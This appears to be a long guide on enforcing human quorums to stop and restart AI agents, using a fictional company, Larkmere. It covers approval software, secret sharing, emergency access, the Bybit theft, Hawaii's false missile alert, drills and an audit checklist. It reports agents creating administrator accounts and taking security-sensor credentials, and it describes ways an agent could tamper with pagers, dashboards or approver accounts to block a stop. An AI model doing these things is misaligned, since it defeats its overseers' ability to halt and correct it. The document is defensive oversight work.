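The arrangement also wakes many people. Larkmere had paged twelve by 02:16 and twelve more by 03:20. If it paged this many people for every alert, staff would soon mute their phones, so the wider pages should go out only after a responder has confirmed that an alert is serious. The timings depend on each deputy having a working security key within reach at two in the morning.

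## How to enforce the quorum in technical systems

Larkmere's charter requires three votes for a restart. If any engineer with an administrator password can type the restart command, the rule works only if those engineers choose to follow it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations in May 2026 to decide before deployment who approves an AI agent's access and who can stop it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. A company then has to build these decisions into the systems that start its agents and issue their credentials.

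Automatic stops may also cover only some requests. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a page for developers who build on the company's models, describes a monitor that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can halt a conversation. It can block requests that the developer's software sends in some ways but only send alerts about others, and it doesn't cover one of OpenAI's interfaces. Signing up for alerts doesn't turn on automatic stopping.

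A record that marks a request as paused shows only that OpenAI registered a block. The developer's program must still stop sending further actions, and nothing undoes the ones it has already completed. A responder should therefore check the bank's records before writing "stopped" in the log.

For restarts, the system that issues credentials is a good place to enforce the quorum. An engineer might start the payment agent's program without permission, but the agent could not pay anybody until enough approvers had released its new credentials.

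### Three ways to enforce a quorum

The simplest method is approval software, which comes with many cloud and access-management products. When someone requests a permission, the software notifies the approvers and grants the permission for a fixed time once enough of them agree. It can enforce rules such as "three votes, including the independent member's", and it records who approved what.

An administrator of the approval software may be able to bypass the quorum by lowering the threshold, adding an approver or resetting an approver's password. OpenAI's agents created administrator accounts in other systems in July, and an agent that did so in the approval software could approve its own restart. Changing the quorum rule or an approver's account should therefore require approval from at least as many people as a restart does.

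Threshold signatures rely less on administrators. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone can check. With a threshold signature, n people each hold a share of the private key, and any k of them can sign an order together without assembling the whole key. The signature covers one exact order, such as "restart payment agent version 14, suppliers only, until 18:00", and fails the check if anyone changes a word. It usually doesn't reveal which holders took part, so the company needs to record that separately. An intruder who can replace the program that checks signatures can still bypass the quorum.

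Secret sharing also divides a key among n people, but k of them rebuild the whole key when they need it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. It relies on the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line.

Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The company picks a random slope, here 3, and uses the line

f(x) = 7 + 3x (modulo 11).

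"Modulo 11" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. At x = 1, 2 and 3, the line gives 10, 13 and 16, which become 10, 2 and 5. Each person receives one of these shares, and the company erases the secret and the slope.

If the first and third people meet, they have the points (1, 10) and (3, 5). The slope is (5 − 10) ÷ (3 − 1), or −5 ÷ 2. Modulo 11, −5 is the same as 6, so the slope is 6 ÷ 2 = 3. The secret is the line's value at x = 0, which is 10 − 3 = 7.

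The first person can't learn anything about the secret from their share alone. A share of 10 fits a secret of 7 with a slope of 3, but it also fits a secret of 4 with a slope of 6, and each of the eleven possible secrets fits with exactly one slope. Real systems use a far larger number than 11, which makes guessing the secret infeasible. For a larger k, the company replaces the line with a curve (a polynomial of degree k − 1) that k points determine.

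The scheme can also give the independent member a veto. Larkmere could split its restart key into two numbers that add up to it, give one to the independent member, and divide the other among the four department heads so that any two of them can reconstruct it. Deputies would hold copies of the shares for their seats, and two copies of the same share would count only once. But if the head of infrastructure is also a deputy for the head of security, he holds two different shares and can meet the two-share requirement alone, so Larkmere still needs its rule that nobody casts two votes.

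| Method | What k approvers produce | Main weakness | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval software | A temporary permission | Administrators can change the rule or the accounts | Routine restarts and new credentials |
| Threshold signature | A signature on one exact order | Approvers may misunderstand what they are signing | Restarting a widely used model, or changing the quorum |
| Secret sharing | The whole key, on one computer | Someone can copy the key and use it again | A sealed backup key, replaced after each use |

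OpenAI protects unreleased model weights with multi-party approval, which is also a quorum, but it doesn't publish how many people must agree or how its systems count them.

### Why a shared key suits a restart

A shared key is slow to use. If a key requires two of its three holders, and a company can reach each holder in time with probability 0.8, enough holders will be available about 90 per cent of the time. If one holder loses a share, the other two must both respond, and the figure falls to 64 per cent. Those two can recover the secret and issue new shares, but only after someone notices the loss.

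A wrong share also causes delay. If the third person supplies 6 instead of 5, the calculation gives 1 instead of 7. The group discovers the mistake only when the key fails to work, and the arithmetic doesn't show who made it.

A company can usually spend an hour looking for a share before it restarts an agent, but an urgent stop can't wait that long. Each responder should therefore hold a complete credential that can stop the agent and do nothing else.

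### The internet's root key

The people who manage the internet's domain name system have used a human quorum since 2010. The system turns names such as example.org into network addresses, and a chain of digital signatures lets devices check that the answers are authentic. ICANN's *Inside the Room* explains that one key is at the top of this chain. ICANN, which coordinates the system, uses the key at ceremonies it typically holds four times a year.

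The key sits inside tamper-resistant devices in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven "Crypto Officers" to activate a device. The officers must come from separate organisations and have no affiliation with ICANN, with its subsidiary PTI, or with Verisign, an American company that helps run the root of the system. This is stricter than Arbitrum's limit on council members from one organisation.

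Each officer brings a key that opens a safe-deposit box holding credentials for the ceremony. According to IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, the officers also witness the proceedings and report on them to the internet community. Recovery key share holders are a separate group whose shares are for restoring the root key from a backup. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists people who kept the same role from 2010 until 2024 or 2025, as well as several former backup representatives.

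In February 2020, a faulty safe delayed Root KSK Ceremony 40 by about three days. During maintenance on 11 February, staff found that they could not open the safe, a day before they needed its contents. In *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40*, Davies (2020) told participants that ICANN might move the ceremony to its replica site in Virginia. Staff instead got the safe open and scheduled the ceremony for 00:00 UTC on 16 February (Davies, 2020, *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC*). More officers would not have helped, because they all depended on the same safe.

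The delay did little harm because each ceremony normally prepares signatures for about three months. An AI company has no comparable reserve when an agent is emptying an account.

The pandemic then kept the officers themselves away. Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020) reports that four representatives sent their safe-deposit keys to staff, who acted as their surrogates at the ceremony of 23 April 2020. The Register (2020) adds that ICANN had considered drilling out three of the boxes, and that the ceremony covered nine months instead of three in case travel remained impossible. Sending the keys was a sensible emergency measure, but a safe-deposit box opens for whoever holds the key, so the boxes could not enforce the independence that the outside officers were there to provide.

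The arrangement has survived both episodes. ICANN reported on 15 October 2026 that it had completed the replacement of the root key as planned. The arrangement is a good precedent for a company that wants to guard a restart key for years, but it does not show whether officers would notice a fraudulent request under time pressure.

### Emergency access

Enforcing a quorum in software can also lock out the people who need to act. If Larkmere's login system fails, nobody can open the approval software, and the responder can't log in to revoke an agent's credentials. Emergency access, also called break-glass access, gives her another way in through sealed, closely logged credentials reserved for when normal channels fail.

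These credentials must not depend on systems that may have failed. An emergency account needs its own password and physical security key, and should work without the company's single sign-on service, office network or paging system. Larkmere should keep at least two such accounts, one in London and one in Vancouver, each with more than one person who can open the envelope. Otherwise a faulty safe or a sleeping holder could block emergency access.

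Each login with emergency credentials should alert several people outside the user's team and add an entry to a log that the account cannot alter. The next day, someone should review the login and replace the credentials, even if the emergency was genuine.

What matters most about an emergency account is what it can do. If one envelope contains a password that gives full access, anyone who reaches the safe can restart an agent alone, despite Larkmere's restart rule. One person should be able to use the emergency account to stop agents, revoke credentials and cut network connections. Restarting an agent should still require several people, perhaps by using secret sharing to split a key among envelopes at different sites.

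Emergency accounts also attract attackers, because they have to work without some of the checks that protect ordinary logins. An attacker who steals an account that can only stop systems can cause an expensive outage but can't start a dangerous agent.

### Keeping the stop path out of the agent's reach

None of these mechanisms helps if the agent can interfere with them. On 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems acted without permission, the NCSC published interim advice titled "Managing the cyber risk of agentic AI" (Heaton, 2026, *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*). It is mainly for organisations whose agents work with considerable autonomy, and the NCSC intends to replace it with formal guidance.

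Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* quotes the guidance's central requirement for stopping agents, which is that an organisation should "always be able to 'pull the plug'" on them. The NCSC warns that, besides ending an agent's program, an organisation may have to quickly restrict the agent's network access and interrupt its communication with the model. These measures work at different points, so one may succeed where another fails.

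The NCSC also warns that agents may find weaknesses in the controls around them. It therefore recommends several layers of isolation, regular checks of how those layers are configured, and logs that nobody can change. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC would separate the place where an agent runs from the supporting infrastructure and from the service that runs the model. If an agent then takes over its own server, neither the model nor the off switch should be on it.

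The same reasoning applies to everything people need to make a decision. An agent that can alter the paging service can keep an alert from reaching anyone, and one that can post in the incident channel can impersonate the head of security. An agent that can reset approvers' passwords may be able to approve requests in their names. OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's security sensors in July, so a company should not assume that agents can't reach its defensive tools.

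An organization can list every component between the first alert and a confirmed stop, then check which ones the agent could change, directly or through an account it might take over. For Larkmere, the list would include the monitor, pager, roster, chat channel, approvers' security keys, stop command and log. Each component within the agent's reach needs to be moved out of reach or have a separate substitute. For example, the stop command could run from an account with another cloud provider, and responders could keep printed phone numbers.

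Short-lived credentials offer some protection if the stop command fails. The NCSC recommends giving each agent its own identity and credentials that last no longer than necessary. If the payment agent's credentials expire every ten minutes unless a separate service renews them, responders can end its access by switching off renewal. Losing contact with that service also ends the agent's access, which makes this a technical form of a default-to-stop rule. The agent may keep working until its current credentials expire, and any others it has stolen are unaffected, so responders should still revoke access directly when they can.

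Outsiders also need a way to reach the responders. According to Turner, the NCSC encourages organisations to make their agents' traffic easy for third parties to attribute, for instance by using network addresses that anyone can look up. Hugging Face might have been able to telephone OpenAI during the July attack if the traffic's source had been identifiable. However, this approach may fail when agents route their traffic through other people's servers.

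Turner also reports the much simpler suggestion of running experiments during office hours until the controls have proved effective. More approvers answer during those hours, and somebody is more likely to be near the off switch.

All this separation costs money, and rarely used systems decay. An independent stop path also puts the power to halt everything in one small system, so the company has to protect it from outsiders as carefully as from its own agents. That effort makes sense for an agent that moves money or writes software inside the company's network, but for one that suggests replies to customers, a person who can close the program is probably enough.

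### Three signatures and a false screen

On 21 February 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, although its wallet required three people to sign each transaction. The wallet used a multi-signature system, which counts separate signatures instead of combining shares of one key. The thieves obtained three genuine signatures, so the system accepted the transaction as designed.

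*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains that the attackers broke into the computer of a developer at Safe{Wallet}, whose website Bybit's signers used to review transactions. They altered the site so that it behaved normally except when Bybit moved money out of the wallet they were targeting. The signers believed they were approving a routine internal transfer, but their signatures gave the attackers control of the wallet. According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, who signed last, said that all the signers saw the same disguised screen with the correct address on it.

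Each signer also had a hardware wallet, a small device that holds a signing key and may have its own display. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports the criticism that the signers approved the transaction without verifying its full details on these devices. Rivas and his co-authors agree that the signers didn't check carefully, but show that the data was not readable to a person and looked much like a legitimate transaction. Bybit had approved a similar one in January. Telling signers to check such data more carefully is therefore a weak defence.

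Approvers of an AI restart could make the same mistake. Suppose the members of Larkmere's restart group all check the same dashboard, and it shows that the payment agent has been repaired and can pay only one supplier. If an intruder or the agent itself has altered the dashboard, the members may approve the restart of an agent with access to every account. Their approvals count as a single judgement in the earlier error calculations because they all relied on the same display. A false display can also prevent a stop by making a misbehaving agent look healthy.

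Separate displays are the most direct defence. The device that signs an approval should show, in plain words, which system will restart, which version, with what permissions and until when. It should work out these details from the order it is about to sign, not copy a description from the dashboard. Rivas and colleagues recommend hardware that displays orders readably, since it can help even when an attacker controls the signer's laptop. They also think Bybit needed a simpler wallet, because its software allowed operations too complicated to explain on a small screen. A restart system that accepts only a few standard orders would likewise be easier to check.

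In a read-back, one approver reads the order aloud over the phone. The other approvers compare it with what their own devices show, and the person who requested the restart checks it against the original request. This takes a minute or two. It would expose a dashboard that showed everyone the wrong permissions, but only if the signing devices showed the right ones and not everyone read from the dashboard.

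The approvers also need evidence from outside the system under repair, such as the bank's records, because an order can be displayed accurately and still be based on a false claim that the agent is safe.

Finally, software can check the signed order against a fixed policy. Rivas and colleagues suggest that such a check might have stopped the Bybit transaction. Larkmere's version could refuse any restart that gives an agent more permissions than it had before the incident, however many people approved it. Legitimate exceptions will arise, as Bybit's January transaction shows, and somebody will have to approve them. They should do so on a different system, because an attacker who controls the first screen can disguise the exception too.

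## How to test the arrangement and recognise failure

Larkmere's charter works only if deputies wake when their phones ring, their security keys work and the stop command reaches every running copy of a model. A company can easily test whether people answer, but it can test the stop command only by stopping running copies of a model.

### Five tests

The first test in the table takes one administrator an hour, and the last shuts down a system the company relies on. A company should pass each test before trying the next, since it learns little from a live stop that fails because of a wrong phone number.

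| Test | How often | What to measure | A result that should worry Larkmere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check of the contact list | Monthly | Share of numbers and security keys that work; share of deputies who know their powers | A responder thinks she needs permission to pause an agent |
| Unannounced page at night | Every three months | Time to first reply; time to quorum | No responder answers within 5 minutes, or no second withdrawal officer within 15 |
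| Table-top exercise without the first approver | Twice a year | Time to quorum, including the transfer of authority; share of deputies who use their powers correctly | People keep waiting for the absent approver after the deadline |
| Live stop of a non-critical system | Twice a year | Time from decision to confirmed stop | A copy is still running after the responder reports success |
| Full stop and restart | Yearly | All of the above, and time to safe restart | The restart group approves with a check missing |

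For the contact check, an administrator calls every number and has each person sign a harmless test message with their security key. She also asks each deputy to say, without notes, what they may do alone, what needs other people's votes and when their authority ends. She should open the safes, because ICANN's staff discovered a faulty safe only a day before they needed it. She should also check expiry dates, because a deputy's written authority or an emergency password can lapse unnoticed, as Lido's unused GateSeal can.

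A drill page sent at night should look real until people answer it. The first message in the incident channel should then tell them it is a drill, before anyone touches a live system. Time to first reply is measured from the page to the first acknowledgement, and time to quorum from the page to the last vote the rule requires. The results must include people who never answer. If three of five people reply after 3, 6 and 9 minutes and two sleep through the page, the average reply time among those who answered is 6 minutes, but a rule that requires four votes never reaches quorum.

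A few drills give only a rough estimate of how often people answer. Suppose Larkmere pages five people in each of four drills and gets 16 answers out of 20. This matches the 80 per cent assumed in the earlier calculations, but the true rate could plausibly be from 56 to 94 per cent (the 95 per cent confidence interval). If each person who answers recognises nine real incidents in ten, as assumed earlier, a 2-of-5 rule would miss about 18 per cent of real incidents at the lower rate and about 0.2 per cent at the higher one. Larkmere should keep adding results for a year or two before using them to change its quorum.

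In a table-top exercise, people talk through an invented incident while a facilitator gives them evidence in stages. The port-sweep alert that OpenAI's staff decided not to act on in June 2026 would make a good scenario. The facilitator removes the first approver without warning, and she leaves the room with her phone off so that nobody can consult her. Later, the facilitator can take away the paging service or show everyone the same false dashboard, as happened to Bybit's signers. The exercise doesn't test whether technical steps work, because participants only say that they would revoke the credentials and don't run the command.

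To test the command with a live stop, Larkmere might choose an agent that summarises internal meetings and secretly start a second copy of it on another server. The clock runs from the decision to stop the agent until someone confirms from outside that both copies have stopped, for example by checking the server list and the logs of the services the agent uses. In Larkmere's fictional overnight incident, the log records the model's withdrawal at 02:30 but not when anyone checked that the last copy was down.

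The full test stops a system that people rely on, such as the payment agent. It should run during office hours on a day without a payroll, with clerks sending payments by hand to show whether they still know how. Time to safe restart is measured from the confirmed stop until the restart group has completed every check and approved limited service. A short time is a good result only if the group skipped no checks, so the facilitator should plant a fault for it to find, such as a harmless copy of the poisoned invoice in the queue. Staff also need a phrase, never used in drills, that means a real emergency has begun.

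Larkmere shouldn't practise withdrawing a model from every customer, because the drill would cause much of the same harm as a false stop. It can instead withdraw an old model that few people use, or ask some customers to take part.

### The false missile alert in Hawaii

On 13 January 2018, phones, televisions and radios across Hawaii carried a warning of an incoming ballistic missile. A worker at the state's emergency management agency had sent it during a drill. In *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018*, a report for the state, Oliveira (2018) found that the worker had opened a menu listing a test alert and a real one, picked the real one and clicked "yes" to confirm.

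The drill that led to Hawaii's false missile alert began during a change of shift. McGinnis (2018), an official at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), told a Senate committee in *Hawaii False Missile Alert* that the day supervisor had expected the night shift to run the drill and was out of the room. The recording that started the drill included the word "exercise" several times but also, by mistake, "this is not a drill". Only the worker at the alert terminal believed the attack was real, so McGinnis concluded that a second officer's sign-off would have prevented the alert. Hara (2018), in *All-Hazards Preparedness Improvement Action Plan and Report*, found that the software could not enforce a two-person rule and that only some shifts followed one.

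The agency knew almost at once that the alert was false, but it took 38 minutes to send a correction through the same channels. DHS OIG's *FEMA's Oversight of the Integrated Public Alert & Warning System (IPAWS)* (2018) gives the timeline. The alert went out at 8:07. Staff cancelled it at 8:12, which kept it from reaching more phones but did not tell people who had already received it that it was false. Staff first called FEMA for advice at 8:26, 19 minutes after the alert. They got through at 8:30 and sent the correction 15 minutes later, at 8:45.

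The agency didn't need FEMA's approval. Oliveira found that the agency mistakenly believed it had to consult FEMA, but staff told the inspectors they knew they could act alone and thought it prudent to ask. Either way, the call accounts for only part of the delay. Hara thought the main cause was the lack of any prepared system for a false alert. The timeline supports his view, because staff had to choose a message type and write the text while the public was still sheltering.

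Staff had run the missile checklist 26 times, according to Oliveira, but this practice had not exposed its lack of a procedure for a false alert. Even the steps for standing down did not include one, and the drill on 13 January ended well before them, after step 7 of 20. The agency's planners had already noticed that the checklist needed an "all clear" section, but the formal review of three exercises in December did not call for one. More drills of the same kind would have made staff quicker at sending alerts but would not have helped them correct a false one.

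Afterwards, the agency introduced a two-person rule for tests and real alerts, and a cancellation command that staff can trigger within seconds, according to the Hawaii Department of Defense's *FAQs Related to the Ballistic Missile False Alert* (2018). Oliveira records that the agency also added an "all clear" option to the menu on 24 January.

The case shows why an organisation should set separate approval rules for an action and its reversal. Sending a missile alert requires two people because a false alert terrifies a whole state. Correcting an alert that staff know is false should require only one person, since every minute of delay prolongs the panic. That officer needs firm evidence, such as word from the military, because a mistaken correction could bring people out of shelter when a missile really is coming.

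For AI systems the numbers are usually reversed, with one person able to stop an agent and several needed to restart it. Larkmere's charter has no quick way to undo a mistaken stop, so a responder who pauses the payment agent by mistake instead of a customer-service agent needs the restart group to restore it. Larkmere could let her and a colleague from another team restore the agent within ten minutes, provided nobody had raised an alert about it and its permissions were unchanged. It should also write the message to customers in advance and send it through the same channel used to announce the stop.

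Drills can themselves cause errors. According to TV Technology, the FCC's final report criticised the state for running an "atypical number of no-notice drills", which increased the potential for error, and for using the same log-in for tests and live alerts. McGinnis recommended regular practice in a closed test environment. A company still needs some surprise pages at night, but it can schedule them away from shift changes and give drills a separate log-in that can't reach live agents.

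### When approval becomes routine

Drills are rare, but people who approve an agent's everyday actions may see dozens of requests a day. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues list "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the ways groups of agents can fail. If ten agents pass work to each other, one fault may produce requests from all of them within minutes.

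A simple queue shows how suddenly this can happen. Suppose a reviewer needs four minutes per request on average, so she can handle μ = 15 an hour, and λ requests arrive each hour. If both arrivals and review times vary at random (exponentially distributed), the average time from request to decision is

1 ÷ (μ − λ) hours.

With 10 requests an hour, a decision takes 12 minutes. With 12 requests it takes 20 minutes, and with 14 it takes an hour, which is five times as long for 40 per cent more requests. At 15 or more, the queue grows without limit.

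The reviewer will probably start reading requests faster. If one request in 200 is dangerous, she must read carefully for more than 13 hours, on average, to come across one, while approving everything unread gives the right answer 99.5 per cent of the time. Colleagues waiting for their agents will also welcome faster approvals. Only the timestamps in the approval log distinguish her from a careful reviewer, and she can fake those by leaving each request open for longer before approving it.

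To measure the load, a company can track requests per reviewer per hour, the share of a shift spent on reviews, the age of the oldest request and how often reviewers refuse or ask a question. At 10 requests an hour, the reviewer in the example is busy two-thirds of the time, which is a reasonable ceiling. Above it, the company should add reviewers, stop requiring approval for harmless requests or have software refuse obviously bad ones. If the queue still grows, the agents should wait, because automatically approving requests that nobody reviews in time would remove the check when reviewers are most overloaded.

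To test whether reviewers notice errors, which load figures don't show, the company can plant requests that contain a deliberate flaw (seeded errors) and count how many the reviewers refuse. For example, a planted request might be to restart an agent with access to every supplier when the repair plan allows access to only one. The system that issues credentials must recognise each planted request and refuse to act on it even after approval, or the company will repeat Hawaii's mistake. Reviewers should learn whether they were right straight after they decide.

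A reviewer who catches 18 of 20 planted errors scores 90 per cent, but their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68 to 99 per cent. Someone who refuses everything would score perfectly, so the company must also count refusals of sound requests. Planted errors tend to resemble faults that somebody has already thought of, so the score may not reflect how well reviewers catch unfamiliar ones. Reviewers may also learn to treat every strange request as a test. This does no harm if they refuse the request, but they must still report it, because eventually one will be real.

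### What AI companies are known to rehearse

Curi (*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, Axios, 9 October 2026) reported that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies were privately preparing for the aftermath of a catastrophic AI event. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cuts off banking, internet access or even power and water. Their planning includes working through worst cases but focuses mainly on educating members of Congress and shaping the laws that might follow.

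An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company "conducts preparedness exercises where teams discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios". Anthropic declined to comment. OpenAI's description fits a table-top exercise, the third of the five tests. Curi doesn't describe any drill in which a company pages its approvers at night, removes one of them or stops a running system. Companies may well run such drills privately, since attackers could learn from published results how long a company takes to respond.

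Earlier exercises also relied largely on discussion. In June 2024, Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia joined the US government for a table-top exercise on an attack against an AI system (Axios, *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, 2024). Participants said that such an attack would need a different playbook from an ordinary hack. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues ran exercises on losing control of AI for the research organisation RAND, and participants' priorities included a detailed response plan made before the crisis (*Infinite Potential*, 2025). Shamir, van Soest and colleagues found that governments depended on whatever information the developer chose to share (*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, 2026). A company's own exercise could include a call to a regulator and record how long the company takes to tell the regulator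 which systems have stopped.

For now, real incidents provide better public measurements than any exercise. On 19 July 2026, OpenAI took five and a half hours from an alert to its first stop, then needed ten more days to find the last known version of its research model. A drill on a harmless agent could have revealed some of that delay earlier.

### An auditor's checklist

An auditor should rely as far as possible on records that the approvers do not write, such as payroll files, cloud bills and a bank's logs. The first five faults in the table are common enough to look for in any company. The last two resemble the cases of the expiring GateSeal and the Hawaii checklist.

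| Fault | How it shows | How to repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Departed staff are on the list | A name on the roster, or an active approver account, is missing from the current payroll | Close approval accounts automatically on a person's last day, move the next deputy up and call everyone on the list |
| One person holds two votes | Two approvals of one decision trace back to the same person, or a member of the group is also a colleague's deputy | Make the software count people instead of seats, pass the second seat to the next deputy and review past decisions that needed the extra vote |
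| Approvers decide in seconds | Decisions take less time than reading the request, refusals are close to zero and seeded errors get through | Cut the number of requests, require a written reason before each vote and repeat the seeded errors a month later |
| A stop leaves copies running | The cloud bill shows continued use, or the agent's credentials still appear in another service's logs | Keep a list of every copy, revoke credentials centrally and confirm each stop from outside |
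| There is no record of a drill | Staff remember an exercise, but nobody can produce its date, participants or times | Run it again within a month, with someone from another team keeping the log |
| Stop authority has lapsed | A deputy's written authority or an emergency credential is past its end date | Renew it, test it and set a reminder a month before the next expiry |
| Drills end at the stop | The logs give times for stops but none for restarts or corrections | Schedule a full stop and restart, and rehearse the message that corrects a mistaken stop |
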